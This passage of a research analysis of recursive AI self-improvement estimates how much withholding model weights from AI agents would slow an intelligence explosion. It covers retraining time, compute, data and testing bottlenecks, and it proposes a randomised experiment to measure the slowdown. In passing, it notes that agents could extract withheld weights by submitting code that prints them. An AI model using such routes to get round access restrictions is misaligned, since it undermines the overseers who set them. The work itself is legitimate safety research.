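Retraining makes the process take about three times as long if the first run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30. Better algorithms make each new day of training more valuable, but at first the new training is small compared with the model's earlier training. After a 100-day run, total effective training rises only 1.6-fold in the first 60 days but reaches 13 times its initial value by day 200. After a 30-day run, the new training outweighs the old much sooner.

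The theoretical analysis gives a smaller delay because it assumes developers gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up. By the time software is improving ten times as fast, the runs are already short. The simulation therefore gives the better estimate if automation arrives abruptly.

Davidson calls the work a rough research note and names several simplifications. The theoretical analysis treats research and training as taking turns, although developers can do both at once, which would reduce the delay. It also assumes that developers can finish a training run faster by spreading it over enough chips. If they can't, retraining could slow improvement much more. Phil Trammell, writing for Epoch AI, argues that models of an intelligence explosion leave out this kind of parallelisation technology.

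Epoch AI estimates that training times for frontier models have grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, which also counts against Davidson's theoretical analysis. The trend makes a smooth transition to short runs less certain, though the analysis could still hold because developers would have more reason to shorten runs once research was much faster. Another weakness of the simulation is that it adds training to an existing model instead of training each model from scratch. Davidson mentions that Ege Erdil has built a version that starts from scratch.

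Davidson and Houlden later added retraining to a simulation with a wide range of assumptions, and it made almost no difference. The chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one year was 57% with retraining and 56% without. In their formula, retraining slows the acceleration, but it also makes the eventual slowdown more gradual as software approaches its limit, which offsets the first effect.

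The length of a development cycle could still matter a great deal if feedback becomes strong. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a reproduction number R to compare the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. An improvement grows from cycle to cycle if R is above 1. However fast the research is, the growth rate cannot exceed ln(R)/τ, where τ is the time an improvement takes to lead to better research. With R = 2 and a six-month cycle, a small improvement can double at most every six months. With a three-month cycle, it could double every three months.

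### What direct editing could save

The difference between the versions with and without retraining is an upper limit on the time direct editing could save by replacing training runs. If edits replaced every run and took no time, banning edits would make the process about three times as long with a 100-day first run (s = 0.67). With a 30-day first run, s would be 0.5, and in the theoretical analysis with N = 5 it would be about 0.16.

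Reaching these limits would require edits that do everything training does, including absorbing new data and using a new architecture. The edits reported so far do far less. Qwen3.5-27B's best edit of itself gained 6.6 points, mostly by helping it finish its answers, and five generations of SELFWRITE gained 1.45 points. Nobody has expressed such gains as a reduction in training compute, so the 1.3-fold gain used above remains hypothetical. But they look much more like one-off gains than a lasting increase in the pace of improvement.

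Agents can also improve without waiting for a training run or editing the weights directly. Davidson lists better prompts, better use of tools and more efficient ways of running the model as improvements that take effect almost immediately. An agent can develop all of these without reading the weights.

Replacing final training runs would free little compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that these runs used 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, report a similar pattern at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never release. Moving the 10% to experiments would give those experiments 11% more compute. In Davidson and Houlden's model, the pace of research rises with compute to the power λ(1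 − α), which is 0.3 at their central values, so progress would be about 3% faster.

### Compute for experiments

Reading the weights could save more compute if, as suggested earlier, it let agents skip some trial runs. Halving the number of experiments needed would have the same effect as doubling the compute for them. With the exponent of 0.3, research would be 2^0.3 ≈ 1.23 times as fast, so withholding the weights would slow it by about 19% (s ≈ 0.19).

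AI researchers' estimates suggest a somewhat smaller effect. Davidson and Houlden cite interviews in which researchers thought that having only a tenth of the compute would slow their progress by 40%. This implies an exponent of about 0.22 and s ≈ 0.14. If experiments were the only limit on research, halving the number needed would double the speed of research, and s would be 0.5. The value of inspection therefore depends heavily on how far good thinking can replace experiments.

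Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They fitted two versions of an economic model in which labour and compute can partly replace each other. They describe the findings as inconclusive in a later paper with Cunningham and colleagues.

A fixed supply of chips could also limit progress, and inspecting the weights wouldn't remove that limit. Some algorithms are better only when developers train larger models. Cunningham and colleagues cite research in which pretraining efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stopped growing. This would halve αλ/β,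 which Davidson and Houlden put at 1.2. Since progress accelerates only if this ratio is above 1, a fall to 0.6 would end the acceleration, which is a much bigger effect than any plausible loss from withholding the weights.

### The cost of checking results

An agent must also find out whether a change works. The earlier figures of 74.8% to 93.6% for testing come from *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026). They are shares of only the tokens that agents used to improve themselves, which Zhang and colleagues call the RSI tax. Testing took up roughly half to three-fifths of all tokens when those used for ordinary tasks are included.

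Zhang and colleagues tested ways of improving an agent's memory, skills or scaffold while its model stayed frozen. The agents ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna and worked through 105 software-repository tasks and 89 command-line tasks. Three methods tested changes by rerunning earlier tasks, often with several versions of the agent. On the command-line tasks with DeepSeek, the EvoSkill method used 497 million tokens to retest existing versions and 182 million on the 89 new tasks.

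Testing accounts for most of the cost in these figures, which limits the benefit of making changes easier to find. Suppose that reading the weights eliminated the cost of proposing a change but left the cost of testing it the same. An agent with a fixed budget could then try 1.34 times as many changes if testing were 74.8% of the original cost, but only 1.07 times as many if it were 93.6%. If progress were proportional to the number of changes tried, withholding the weights would mean s = 0.25 or 0.06, respectively. The effect could be larger if inspection let the agent reject bad changes before testing them. This is only a rough comparison because Zhang and colleagues did not study weight editing.

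Much of the testing may also be unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues built a simple alternative that keeps a note of at most 2,048 tokens and revises it after failures, without testing the revision. It matched or beat the accuracy of all three methods that test their revisions, in each of the four combinations of model and task set, with about a third of the tokens. In one comparison, the note-taking agent solved 78.7% of the command-line tasks with 215 million tokens, while Meta-Harness, one of the three, solved 77.5% with 763 million.

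This accuracy gap is one task out of 89, and Zhang and colleagues ran each combination once, so the small differences could easily be due to chance. The difference in cost is far too large to explain that way. But the note contains lessons for using a frozen model, whereas a developer could hardly install a new model after so little testing, since a bad one would affect all later work.

### Data

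Better training data may account for much of what researchers call algorithmic progress, as Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. He points out that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each have revenues of around $1 billion, and he thinks most of this comes from large AI companies. If data does matter this much, a loop that improves algorithms but not data would be slower than past trends suggest.

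Forethought expects data problems to slow an intelligence explosion without stopping it. Current models learned today's research methods from a huge amount of human writing and code, but AI will have to produce its own training data for the new methods it invents. Data quality will also be harder to raise once it exceeds what human experts can provide. Forethought argues that these problems lengthen every step by a similar factor, so later steps can still be faster than earlier ones. If every step took 50% longer, s would be 0.33. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the process take more than twice as long (s = 0.5).

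Others expect a longer delay. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, argues in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that AI research involves many skills that people learn only through experience and have never written down. He thinks collecting this knowledge and learning to use it could add several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, says there are too few experts to produce them quickly. Their objection is strongest for the period before AI can do all of AI research, a period in which Forethought also considers serious data problems plausible.

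Access to weights would help little with missing expertise. Inspecting activations might show which skill a model lacks and help an agent choose better examples, but someone would still have to supply the examples.

In a METR note (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill conclude that the evidence for any single bottleneck isn't overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. The available estimates are too uncertain to rank the bottlenecks reliably, but several bottlenecks could slow improvement more than withholding the weights would.

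### An experiment to measure s

A randomised experiment could replace these rough estimates. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, and point out that AI agents would make such an experiment cheaper. Such an experiment could also randomly vary access to weights.

The design would extend the comparison suggested earlier for PostTrainBench, in which only one of two matched groups of agents can inspect weights and activations. In the extended version, both groups could also submit training code and weight edits, and inspection would count against the compute budget of the group allowed to do it. The training service would have to return only a fixed set of results to the other group, because its agents could otherwise submit code that prints the weights.

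A suitable set might contain 45 tasks, with 15 each on choosing training data, improving a learning algorithm and finding faults in a trained model. PostTrainBench and AI4AI-Bench could supply many of the first two kinds. Another possible source is Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index*, which tests agents on architecture, algorithms and data. In five tasks of each kind, the model under study should be a copy of the agent, which requires an agent with open weights. Comparing these tasks with the others would show whether access to a model's own weights is worth more than access to another model's.

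The main outcome should be the compute an agent needs to reach a preset score on a test it cannot see. If the agent needs T₁ with access to its weights and T₀ without, access saves a fraction s = 1 − T₁/T₀ of the compute. Some agents will never reach the target. The analysis should record them as needing more than the compute budget, because leaving them out would hide the cases where access made success possible. Comparing final scores with and without access would show whether access also changes the level at which improvement stops.

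The number of runs depends on how much chance affects them. For each pair of runs on the same task, let d = ln(T₀/T₁), which equals −ln(1 − s) if chance plays no part. To have an 80% probability of detecting an average difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment needs about

n = 7.85 × σ² / δ²

pairs, where σ is the standard deviation of d. Suppose σ is 0.5, so that luck alone often makes one run take 1.6 times as long as the other. Detecting s = 0.2 then takes 40 pairs, and detecting s = 0.1 takes 177.

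Four pairs on each of the 45 tasks would give 180 pairs, or 360 runs. Access will help more on some tasks than others, which makes the average less certain. If the true value of d varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.2, the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect is about s = 0.13. At PostTrainBench's limit of ten hours on one H100 per run, the experiment would take 3,600 GPU-hours, though tasks on copies of the agent might need more.

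The result would apply only to the kinds of work tested. If that work takes up half of a project's time and its s is 0.2, that half takes 25% longer and the whole project takes 12.5% longer, so s for the project is 0.11. Researchers should also repeat the experiment with a weaker and a stronger agent from the same family. If s is clearly larger for the stronger agent, withholding the weights would slow later generations more than the present one.
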